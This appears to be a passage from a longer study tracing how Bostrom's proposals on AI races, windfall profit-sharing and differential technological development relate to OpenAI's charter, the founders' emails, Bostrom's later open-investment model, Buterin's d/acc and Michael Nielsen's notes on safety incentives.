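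In this example, firms would have to pledge about 65 per cent of the prize to eliminate the risk. If the prize is the $5 trillion profit from the 2020 report, Bostrom's ceiling would take 80 per cent of it, which is more than enough. The report's brackets would take about 10 per cent, which would lower the risk only from 60 to 56 per cent. Replacing the ceiling with brackets protects the incentive to earn, but in this model it loses most of the safety benefit.

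Bova and colleagues also worked out when firms would want to join. If two firms in a typical race sign before anyone knows who is ahead, they gain from pledging everything as long as *d*, their dislike of donating, is no more than about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they gain even when *d* is higher. Once everyone knows who is ahead, some version of the clause benefits all firms whenever *d* is 0.5 or less, unless the leader is already far enough ahead to be completely safe and would gain nothing by donating.

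These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal would block it. The paper also finds that firms rarely want to leave the clause partway through the race, and concludes that early pledges are credible. But once the race is over, the winner no longer needs its rivals to be careful, so it has nothing to gain by paying. The paper acknowledges that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, and answers that firms have so much to gain from a working clause that they will look for credible ways to bind themselves. But that incentive doesn't itself give them a way to do so.

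### Signatories and OpenAI's profit cap

The clause had no signatories in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues could only predict that firms would find it worth signing. They considered the matter urgent because the promise becomes more expensive as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe planned to promote the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. The Future of Life Institute still calls the clause "a proposed mechanism" in a later discussion of how to share the wealth from AI.

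In 2019 OpenAI changed from a non-profit to what it called a "capped-profit" company, in which first-round investors could earn no more than 100 times what they had put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI said this would let it raise the money it needed while keeping its charitable mission. Unlike the windfall clause, the cap depended on each investor's return, not on the firm's profits or the size of the world economy.

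O'Keefe and colleagues list the cap among the precedents for their clause and describe it as similar to one possible version, but they do not trace it to Bostrom's book. Bostrom did attend Altman's "AGI Weekend", OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report, and O'Keefe was working at OpenAI when it was published. But a non-profit that needed investors might well have thought of limiting their returns without reading Bostrom.

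OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in its 2025 restructuring. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and investors received ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company and a right to more if its value grew enough. A fixed stake is worth something even if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the cap would have given the non-profit almost all returns beyond a certain point, which is what Bostrom wanted if profits became extreme. A windfall clause might have been harder to remove, since a contract would have required the firm to pay an outside distributor.

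### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading the gains through share ownership. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation, and people worldwide could buy shares in them. In his example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with ten votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a common framework for responsible AI, and founders and other key parties might hold shares with 1,000 votes. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent each.

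The country where a company was based would promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. Placing some of the company's data centres abroad would make it harder for the country to break that promise. Bostrom wants to rely on property law because it is well established and may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Powerful shareholders would also have a personal reason to defend it. He describes the model as "basically the status quo" and says he does not have a very high level of conviction in it, but he wants it worked out in enough detail to compare with the alternatives.

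One alternative is for the United States to nationalise AGI development. Bostrom points out that this would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two plans by the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in the national project, the coefficient for its ownership would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

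The comparison favours his model only slightly, and it uses share ownership in general, which may be less concentrated than ownership of the leading AI companies. He himself notes that a few people hold the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. People too poor to buy shares would have to depend on taxes, or on governments and charities that invested for them. Under the 2014 clause, they would have received an equal part of the excess without buying anything.

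An international project could in principle include everyone. But Bostrom thinks that those who now hold power and money would probably not support one, that it would take a long time to set up, and that it would have trouble keeping secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. He also worried about the security of a joint project in 2014, but his alternative has changed. In the book he settled on a moral norm, partly because it would not speed up AI. In the single-company version of the new model, governments could subsidise the company, restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips and waive antitrust law to help it build a big lead. The subsidies might well bring AGI sooner.

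Bostrom is still concerned about races, and he hopes that rival countries would race less hard if they could share in the leading company's profits and voting rights. In the 2013 model, a bigger lead and lower enmity both make disaster less likely, so the new plan pursues the same aims as the old one by different means. He admits that a stake in an American company would not currently be enough to make rivals such as China give up their own projects.

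Bostrom also considers whether anyone would need shares if AI made its owners extremely rich. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. This is the argument from his paper with Dafoe and Flynn that a little generosity is enough when wealth is vast. He doesn't want to rely on it, because people may care about having more than others, and a government deciding whether to race is unlikely to be very reassured by the prospect of a future gift.

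The Future of Life Institute has raised the possibility of a fund owned by all of humanity, with a share for everyone born on Earth. This is closer to Bostrom's original clause, because people would not have to buy their shares. The fund would still need money, which the windfall clause could provide if firms signed it and paid.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers an international project to regulated private enterprise. Such a project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, and closer government involvement could improve security. Bostrom's single company could also reduce racing by having a monopoly, so the disagreement is mostly about who should control the monopoly. Forethought accepts that centralisation could lead to abuses of power and less innovation, and also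 worries about bureaucracy and bad decisions.

Readers of Bostrom's paper raised more basic objections. One doubted that a company answerable to shareholders was suited to making decisions that human survival might depend on. Another would accept the model only if regulators made the company put most of the investment into safety research. A third wanted to stop AGI altogether because they expected every known plan for the world after AGI to end in the deaths of the people they loved. Bostrom replied that he was comparing ways to govern AGI development, not asking whether it was desirable, and that someone who wanted to stop it completely would presumably not choose his model.

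## The text and drafting of the laboratories' charters

The windfall clause had no signatories in 2020, but by then OpenAI had published its own promises about who should benefit from AGI and what it would do in a race. It made them in the December 2015 announcement of its founding and in its April 2018 charter, which is much closer to Bostrom's proposals. The founders' emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit, show how their thinking changed between the two.

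### From sharing AI to sharing its benefits

In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole". This resembles the first half of Bostrom's common good principle, but OpenAI had a particular method in mind, which was to make AI "an extension of individual human wills" and spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and it would share any patents with the world. Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes Sam Altman, one of the lab's two co-chairs, telling the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be free for everybody to use and that he did not want one entity "a million times more powerful than any human".

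In 2015, OpenAI had much the same aim as Bostrom but favoured nearly the opposite means. Bostrom's principle doesn't require openness. A single project could build superintelligence in secret and still comply, provided that everyone benefited. Bostrom also came to argue that openness shrinks the leading project's advantage and leaves it less time to work on safety.

OpenAI's founding announcement may have been more cautious at first. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted on FLI's website in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI says AI should be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's own site a day later. The version now on that site omits "safely", but it is not clear when OpenAI removed the word. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) already left it out on 17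 December, but quoted the announcement loosely.

The Slate Star Codex essay argues against the whole plan with a parable about a cheap nuclear weapon that usually destroys a hemisphere if its builder makes a mistake. To prevent any one country from monopolising the weapon, the elites send instructions for building it to every household in the world, and both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

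On 2 January 2016 somebody sent the essay to Elon Musk, the other co-chair, and warned him that open-sourcing AI might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence on the LessWrong forum, includes the reply from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director. Sutskever accepted the essay's reasoning for the case of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow very suddenly. He agreed that if safe AI was also harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk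 agreed in a one-word reply, "Yup".

The charter follows Sutskever's interpretation. OpenAI promises "broadly distributed benefits" and no longer mentions distributing AI. It expects to publish less because of "safety and security concerns", but expects sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is the charter's nearest equivalent to differential technological development, since OpenAI would hold back dangerous knowledge and spread protective knowledge. Bostrom recommended something similar in his Asilomar slides and his paper on openness, but Sutskever wrote his email a year before the Asilomar conference.

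Some of the reasons in the emails are less public-spirited. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes". In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote that a laboratory too small to compete with Google might just be helping Google "for free" by publishing. Secrecy can protect a laboratory's competitive position as well as the public, but OpenAI mentions only protecting the public in the charter.

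OpenAI also promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The second promise goes further than Bostrom's principle or Asilomar principle 23, which cover who benefits but not who is in charge. The charter is weaker in other respects, as it has no counterpart to their "widely shared ethical ideals" and no threshold or fixed share of profits like those in a windfall clause.

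The charter doesn't mention superintelligence. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a much lower bar. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI's blog did not use the word "superintelligence" between 2015 and 2022. Shared wording is therefore less useful for tracing the book's influence on OpenAI than it was for principle 23.

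### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI says in its charter that it is concerned about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

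In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader neglects safety only because a second team might overtake it. If there are only two teams and the second has credibly promised to withdraw, the leader can take every precaution and still win, so the risk falls to zero. If a third team has made no such promise, the leader still has to worry about being overtaken by it.

However, the clause applies only when another project is ahead, and does not commit OpenAI to slowing down if OpenAI is in front. It also depends on whether OpenAI considers the other project value-aligned and careful. In the model's terms, a team that thinks well of its rival has low enmity towards it, and such races are already less dangerous. The promise would do the most good between bitter rivals, but they are the least likely to consider each other value-aligned and careful.

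DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, was a rival of this kind to OpenAI's founders. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The next year Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Musk that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship". If they still believed this in 2018, DeepMind, the laboratory that worried them most, would not have qualified for their help.

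The trigger also requires a good deal of judgement. Somebody has to estimate a rival's chances, although the rival may be hiding its progress, and two projects could pass the threshold at about the same time. But OpenAI made the promise early, as Bostrom had advised, when it was far from certain of winning. In December 2018 Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside Google at zero. A laboratory that expects to lose gives up little by promising to help the winner, though Sutskever and Brockman were more hopeful than Musk, so the promise may have seemed a bigger sacrifice to them.

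Bostrom and OpenAI both argue that competitors will run out of time for safety, but they propose different remedies. Bostrom proposed a shared moral norm and considered a joint international project. OpenAI's one-sided promise to withdraw is more specific than the norm and much easier to arrange than the project. In a March 2019 draft announcement of its new profit-making arm, OpenAI interpreted the charter as a willingness "to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received nothing. Armstrong and colleagues had recommended merging projects, but the draft was written a year after the charter, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI understood the clause than of where the clause came from.

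The charter's "Cooperative orientation" section promises active cooperation with "other research and policy institutions" and a global community to address AGI's challenges. It does not mention competitors, so only the stop-and-assist clause covers the rivals whose behaviour concerned Bostrom.

### Why OpenAI wanted to lead

The charter departs most from the book in its claim that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Bostrom leaned towards thinking it better for superintelligence to arrive later, and in the 2013 model an additional team, such as OpenAI, usually makes a race more dangerous.

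Altman had given his reasons in an email to Musk in May 2015. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit. Bostrom was willing to grant something similar about whether development could be stopped, but he then asked when and in what circumstances people should develop a technology, whereas Altman wrote about who should develop it first. By Bostrom's definition, a race needs only the fear of being overtaken, and Altman was proposing to enter one because of that fear.

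There is a reasonable case for Altman's decision. If AGI is coming anyway, a careful developer may do more good by building it than by advising a careless one. A leading laboratory can also influence what others regard as normal and study safety on the most capable systems. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI needed the best results every year, more staff, about eight times as many AI training chips, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". With enough money, he wrote, it would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

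But every laboratory can reason this way. Each may believe that it is the careful one, and each that joins the race gives the others more reason to hurry. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause also matters less in practice because OpenAI wants to hold the technical lead, and the clause can take effect only if that plan has failed.

### What Altman took from the book

The best evidence connecting the book with OpenAI is *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), written before OpenAI existed. In it, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's "excellent book" as the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also repeated the book's argument that a machine could wipe people out without malice, just by taking their resources.

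Altman proposed remedies in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, which does not mention Bostrom. He wanted governments to monitor progress, require safeguards, and fund groups that complied, especially those doing safety research. Beyond a certain point, for example, developers might have to work only on computers with no network connection. He acknowledged that such rules would probably prevent only accidents. He also wanted the first superhuman machine to be able to detect others under development, but take no action against them.

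Altman wrote that regulation should ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". This resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, except that it distinguishes between developers rather than technologies. It is closer to the exception in Bostrom's 2002 paper, where Bostrom welcomed military advances by countries "we identify as responsible". Altman's post does not propose that rivals collaborate or that firms promise to share their profits. Like Dafoe, Altman credited the book for its account of the danger, not for its strategic advice.

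Altman may have heard that advice in conversation, since several people who read his drafts were close to Bostrom's circle. He thanks Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it funded FHI and later joined OpenAI's board, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI, where Carl Shulman had worked on the race model. He gives special thanks to Dario Amodei, who later worked at OpenAI and then led Anthropic. These connections make it likely that Altman could have heard about all three proposals, but they don't show which ones he accepted.

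### Earlier versions of the charter's clauses

OpenAI introduces the charter as a strategy refined over two years, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. OpenAI does not name these people, and the emails do not show who wrote the first draft. But earlier versions of most of the main clauses appear in the founders' writing.

| Charter, 2018 | Earlier version | Bostrom's book |
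|---|---|---|
| AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | "humanity as a whole" (announcement, December 2015) | Common good principle |
| No uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Power "not overly concentrated" (Musk, December 2015) | Not in the common good principle |
| "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" | "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" (Brockman, January 2018) | No close match |
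| Stop competing and assist | No "down-to-the-wire race" (Brockman, January 2018) | Same worry, different remedy |
| "Cutting edge of AI capabilities" | "the best AI results each year" (Sutskever, July 2017) | Leans towards a later arrival |
| Less publishing in future | "less open" (Sutskever, January 2016) | Delay dangerous technologies |

Brockman's email of 31 January 2018 is the most revealing because he wrote it only two months before the charter. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he told Musk. The 2013 model likewise gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. But Brockman's comparison was to the Cold War. He wanted OpenAI to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the slogan of people who would rather live under communism than fight a nuclear war. Someone who knew the slogan could have arrived at the stop-and-assist clause without reading Bostrom or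 seeing the model.

Brockman also had a practical motive. He listed these points among ways to keep the "moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool. Earlier that day Musk had written that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. A public commitment to humanity might attract people and money that OpenAI could not otherwise get.

The language about power goes back to December 2015, when Musk drafted an opening paragraph in which AI would evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". This phrase is closer to Bostrom's "widely shared ethical ideals" than anything in the charter, but Altman left it out of the revision he sent back about an hour later. He kept the point about concentration, writing that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

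Two years later the founders had to apply that idea to Musk, one of their own. By OpenAI's account, he wanted to be chief executive of a new for-profit company, with a majority of its shares and initial control of its board, and the others refused because no individual should have absolute control. OpenAI published this while Musk was suing it, so it had an interest in presenting the refusal as a matter of principle. But Sutskever and Brockman had made the same argument to Musk in September 2017, when they warned him against any arrangement in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to". That quarrel and their fear of DeepMind are enough to explain why the charter has a clause about power.

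On 2 April 2018, Altman sent a complete draft of OpenAI's charter to Musk, who had already left the board. The draft defined AGI by its performance at most economically valuable "creative" work, and OpenAI removed the word "creative" before publication. Otherwise the published charter is almost identical, and the stop-and-assist clause differs only in punctuation and in spelling out the number two. Musk replied "Sounds fine" in less than an hour. If anyone argued over the clause, they did so earlier or elsewhere.

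### Why the emails do not settle the matter

Nobody in the readable parts of the emails mentions Bostrom or credits the book as the source of a clause. This is weaker evidence against influence than it might seem, because the archive has many redactions and one commenter believes that powerful people discuss sensitive matters by phone to avoid leaving a record. Another commenter replied that this was overstated and said, without giving a source, that Musk and Altman had both read the book and met Bostrom at least once in 2015. Altman's blog post is much better evidence that he knew the book.

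Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's origins as a non-profit, came to trial in 2026. The founders' early concern about AI was part of the background, but the judge told lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about its dangers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Neither side had much reason to ask which books had influenced the charter, so the case was unlikely to settle that question.

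### DeepMind, Google and Anthropic

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in January 2014, they negotiated an agreement to set up an ethics board as a safeguard. Bostrom's book appeared that summer, so it cannot be the source, although his earlier papers might have contributed. An ethics board also differs in kind from his three proposals. It concerns who supervises a developer, and does not in itself address the order in which technologies are developed, rivalry between teams or the distribution of gains.

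Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, two months after OpenAI's charter and after employees had protested against a military contract. The principles call for AI that is socially beneficial, safe and accountable to people, and they originally ruled out weapons. They include a general form of the idea that AI should benefit society, but no commitments about races between laboratories, slowing dangerous technologies or sharing exceptional profits. The dispute over military work explains their content better than *Superintelligence* does.

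Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This overlaps with the common good principle, but the wording is so general that it is very weak evidence of borrowing. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has argued that it needs to work at the frontier. Its main reason is that some safety research requires the most capable models. Among these laboratories' founding texts, only OpenAI's charter includes a promise to step aside for a rival.

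### Researchers who joined the laboratories

Several people from Bostrom's institute later went to work for AI developers. Miles Brundage, who had criticised the book's assumptions in 2015, moved from FHI to OpenAI in 2018. Cullen O'Keefe was at OpenAI by the time his report on the windfall clause came out in 2020, and Allan Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind in 2021. They knew the proposals in detail and could raise them with people who had never read the book.

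O'Keefe and Dafoe joined AI laboratories too late to have influenced the 2018 charter as employees. Brundage moved that year, but the founders had already expressed the ideas behind the charter's main clauses in emails written between 2015 and January 2018. Hiring someone also doesn't show that a laboratory has adopted that person's views. Brundage disagreed with parts of *Superintelligence*, and a laboratory that already worries about AI races has good reason to hire people who study them.

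## Differential technological development after the book

Differential technological development is Bostrom's advice to speed up protective technologies and slow dangerous ones. The Asilomar Principles and Dafoe's 2018 agenda leave it out, but other writers took it up, and several name him. They also changed it, sometimes in ways that conflict with what he recommended.

Before the book, Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI, and Anna Salamon had proposed a version of the idea for AI. They called it "differential intellectual progress", and it meant that work on AI safety should outpace work on AI capabilities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) extends this to philosophy, the social sciences and education, on the grounds that society needs wisdom before it gets more powerful tools. The essay also notes that the policy could backfire if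 the people pursuing the fastest breakthroughs kept going while everyone else slowed down to think, because careful people would then be less likely to win the race. Someone who says that safety should outpace capabilities may therefore have got the idea from MIRI rather than the book, though MIRI and Bostrom were too close for MIRI to count as an independent source.

### The 2022 paper

The paper *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into advice for research funders and regulators. Its co-authors include Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at FHI. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, based partly on the paper, covers much of the same ground. It credits the concept to the 2014 book, although Bostrom had published the idea in 2002. The book had evidently become the standard reference, but people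 who worked with Bostrom hardly needed it to learn about the idea.

The paper sorts technologies by their effect on a risk.

| Class | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does gradual harm or makes a catastrophe possible | Research that makes a pathogen spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less dangerous | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons |
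| Defensive | Reduces the harm but leaves the risky technology as it is | Vaccines |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

How dangerous a technology is depends partly on which technologies people already have when it arrives. Sandberg imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages, which would have spared the Americas massive epidemics. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come first. Differential technological development means looking for such pairs in advance and changing their relative timing.

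They could do that by delaying the dangerous technology, but Sandberg is more interested in speeding up the protective one, because bans have a mixed record. In the 1990s the United States tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad and largely failed, since code is easy to share. A 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has done better, but few governments seem to want such weapons. He concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can enforce the decision. Bans tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight.

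The number of decision-makers gives Bostrom another reason to prefer accelerating protective research, which needs only one willing funder, to delaying harmful research, which needs everybody to agree. Suppose 20 laboratories each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful project is worth doing. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. The same arithmetic favours protective research. If ten funders each have an independent 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the probability that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 per cent.

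Encryption shows how the approach works when conditions are good. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use. Cryptographers can foresee this from how such a computer works and design new encryption that withstands it. The new encryption is a defensive technology, since it leaves quantum computers unchanged. It has to arrive well before them, because an eavesdropper can store messages today and decrypt them years later. Governments and companies can fund and install it early without slowing down quantum computing. Sandberg calls this a clear example of differential technology development, and mentions the work of Google and the US National Security Agency. But an intelligence agency has its own reasons for protecting secrets, so although the example fits Bostrom's principle, it isn't evidence that anyone followed it.

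Biotechnology is harder, because the dangerous and useful methods are often the same. A malicious customer could order parts of a pathogen from companies that make DNA. Sandberg wants research on ways to screen orders that go beyond comparing them with a list of known pathogens. Machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench will need their own safeguards, since their owners don't have to order from a company.

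In his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Panoptic dual-use management*, Sandbrink proposed that funders score virology projects for the risk of misuse and use the score as a tiebreaker between projects near the funding cutoff. This would be a small burden for funders and would give researchers a reason to propose safer work. It would not stop a dangerous project with excellent reviews, for which Sandbrink relies on existing oversight.

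Governments can also create a market for a protective technology. The paper's model is low-emission energy. According to Sandberg, the price of solar modules falls by about 20 per cent each time total shipments double, so after ten doublings a module costs about 11 per cent of its original price. Early buyers therefore make the technology cheaper for later ones. It is less clear what a government would buy to get the same effect in AI safety, which is mostly research rather than a manufactured product.

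Sandberg warns that the approach works poorly for general-purpose technologies because their effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, yet he calls the approach "very clear" for AI, since disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before a method of making it safe. The two claims are compatible, because one can know that the safety method should come first without knowing which research will bring it closer.

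*Differential technology development* (2022) made more modest claims for the idea with each revision. The first version proposed a "responsible innovation principle", but by December 2023 the paper described an "approach" and "one lens" that might suggest options for fuller consideration. The peer-reviewed version, one of the fullest treatments of Bostrom's proposal, appeared in *Science and Public Policy* as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024). It includes his phrase among its keywords, but not in its title or abstract. The advice became stronger in one respect. The first version suggested delaying risk-increasing technologies, and the paper later suggested that it might be right to "delay or halt" them.

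The paper by Sandbrink and colleagues has some readers outside the institute. A course called Biosecurity Fundamentals assigns it and asks students to apply the framing to risks from AI and biotechnology.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, brought a version of the idea to a wider public in November 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen had argued for technological progress with few reservations. Buterin shared much of his enthusiasm but wanted to favour technologies that make defence easier than attack, an approach he called d/acc. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him as saying that the "d" stands for "defensive", or perhaps "decentralized" or "differential".

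Buterin's use of "differential", an unusual word in this setting, suggests a debt to Bostrom's term, though Buterin could have picked it up from anyone else who used it after 2002. *Beyond Defensive Technology*, a forum post on whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence, does connect the ideas, listing Bostrom, the 2022 paper and Buterin's idea as its background.

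Buterin changed the proposal most by adding a condition about power. He objects to rescue plans that would give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and trust them not to misuse it. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, because it could make necessary rules easier to enforce. A global surveillance system run by a few officials would not meet Buterin's condition, even if it prevented every attack.

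Buterin (2024) also has a broader list of technologies in *The d/acc Vision*, a talk at an Ethereum conference. It includes security, biological defence and tools for public reasoning, but also longevity and decentralised AI. Longer lives may be well worth having, but they don't protect anyone from an attack. A list that includes everything its supporters like is less useful to a funder deciding what should come first.

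Buterin later also developed the other half of Bostrom's principle, slowing dangerous technology, although the name "d/acc" refers only to acceleration. In a follow-up, which ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) summarises, he proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. He also wanted a way to impose a "soft pause" through industrial hardware, cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent to give defenders time to catch up. Whoever could trigger the pause would have a great deal of power, so by his own standards Buterin needs to spread that control widely.

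Buterin's optimism about defence rests partly on history. He argues that one version of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and the next version fixes it, citing smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. But people had years to notice and respond to each of those problems. If a superintelligence got out of control, there might be no next version. The examples support d/acc for harms that build up slowly, but Bostrom was worried about a transition that people might have to get right the first time.

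### Why markets do not deliver it

Two days after Buterin's essay appeared, the researcher Michael Nielsen praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) for combining ideas that people usually think are in tension. He then wrote about the underlying principle in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), where he asks why societies are good at some kinds of safety and bad at others.

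His answer is the "safety loop". The de Havilland Comet became the first commercial jet aircraft in the early 1950s, and three crashed in the first year. Passengers could see the danger, the Comet never recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Nobody had to tell them to put safety first, because they would otherwise have lost their customers.

The loop is weak when the buyer does not bear the harm. Nielsen lists harms that fall on other people, take a long time to appear, are hard to measure, or are spread thinly over many victims. For example, refrigerator manufacturers replaced ammonia, which could poison a household, with CFCs, which were much safer for the owner. But CFCs damaged the ozone layer, which owners could not have noticed at home, and governments had to deal with that by treaty.

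Nielsen's account helps to settle part of Miles Brundage's disagreement with the book. Brundage thought customers might reward careful AI companies, and they probably will when the care protects them from harms such as bad advice or leaked data. They have much less reason to care whether a stranger can use the same product to attack a power station. A company can therefore address every customer complaint and still do very little about the risks that concerned Bostrom.

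Taxing risky activities is one remedy, but Nielsen notes that people have often solved such problems in other ways, commonly by combining government action with open collaboration. He also suggests contracts that make it easier for people to fund public goods together, and "provably beneficial surveillance", which he admits is speculative. Institutions such as markets and science amplify some activities more than others, and he wants them to amplify protective technology much more strongly. He doesn't claim to know how to do this, and calls the notes frustrating because they contain better problems instead of solutions.

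He is also less dismissive of bans than Bostrom was in 2002. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. This doesn't answer Bostrom's worry about technologies for which a single breach is fatal, but differential development only needs a ban to delay a weapon until the defence is ready. If the defence takes eight years to develop, an imperfect ban that delays the weapon by ten is enough.

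Nielsen's most serious doubt is whether anyone can say which technologies are protective. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but a country with one may be more willing to strike first. Vaccines protect people, but an army can release a disease more safely after vaccinating its own soldiers. Some people told him that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive because they would help humans keep up with AI, while others said they are obviously offensive because companies or governments could use them to control people. Bostrom classified superintelligence as protective in his 2002 paper, and Nielsen suspects that few people would do so now.

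He recommends using the category cautiously, with regular reviews by independent evaluators from different backgrounds. This would help most with new technologies whose long-run effects are uncertain. Flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety don't need such scrutiny, but Bostrom designed the principle for the difficult cases.

Nielsen takes the term "differential technological development" from the 2002 paper and quotes a fuller definition from Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention may by default destroy the civilisation that makes it. The main phrases of that definition had appeared in *Superintelligence* five years earlier, so a citation count would again miss the book's contribution to the wording.

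### When safety research advances capabilities

In AI, the same research often advances both protective and dangerous technologies. Nielsen writes that some work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. A likely example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it partly as a safety method, and it later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. The chatbots' success attracted money and competitors to the field.

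Bostrom's standard is how much of a head start safety work gains over dangerous capabilities. Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away and a method of controlling it is twelve years away. A research project then brings the method forward by four years. If it also brings the capability forward by one year, the method arrives a year early. If it brings the capability forward by five years, the method arrives three years late instead of two, so the project has made the problem worse even though its safety research succeeded completely. Nobody can measure these dates in advance, but the example shows why a list of safety results is not enough to judge a project.

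A higher score on a safety test may also reflect only greater general ability, if scores on that test rise with ability from one model to the next. For example, a model that knows more facts will usually do better on a test of truthful answers, even if its developers have done nothing to make it more honest. To find out whether safety has improved independently of ability, researchers need to compare models of similar ability or use tests on which ability alone does not help. A funder who doesn't check this might pay for faster progress in capabilities and record it as protective work.

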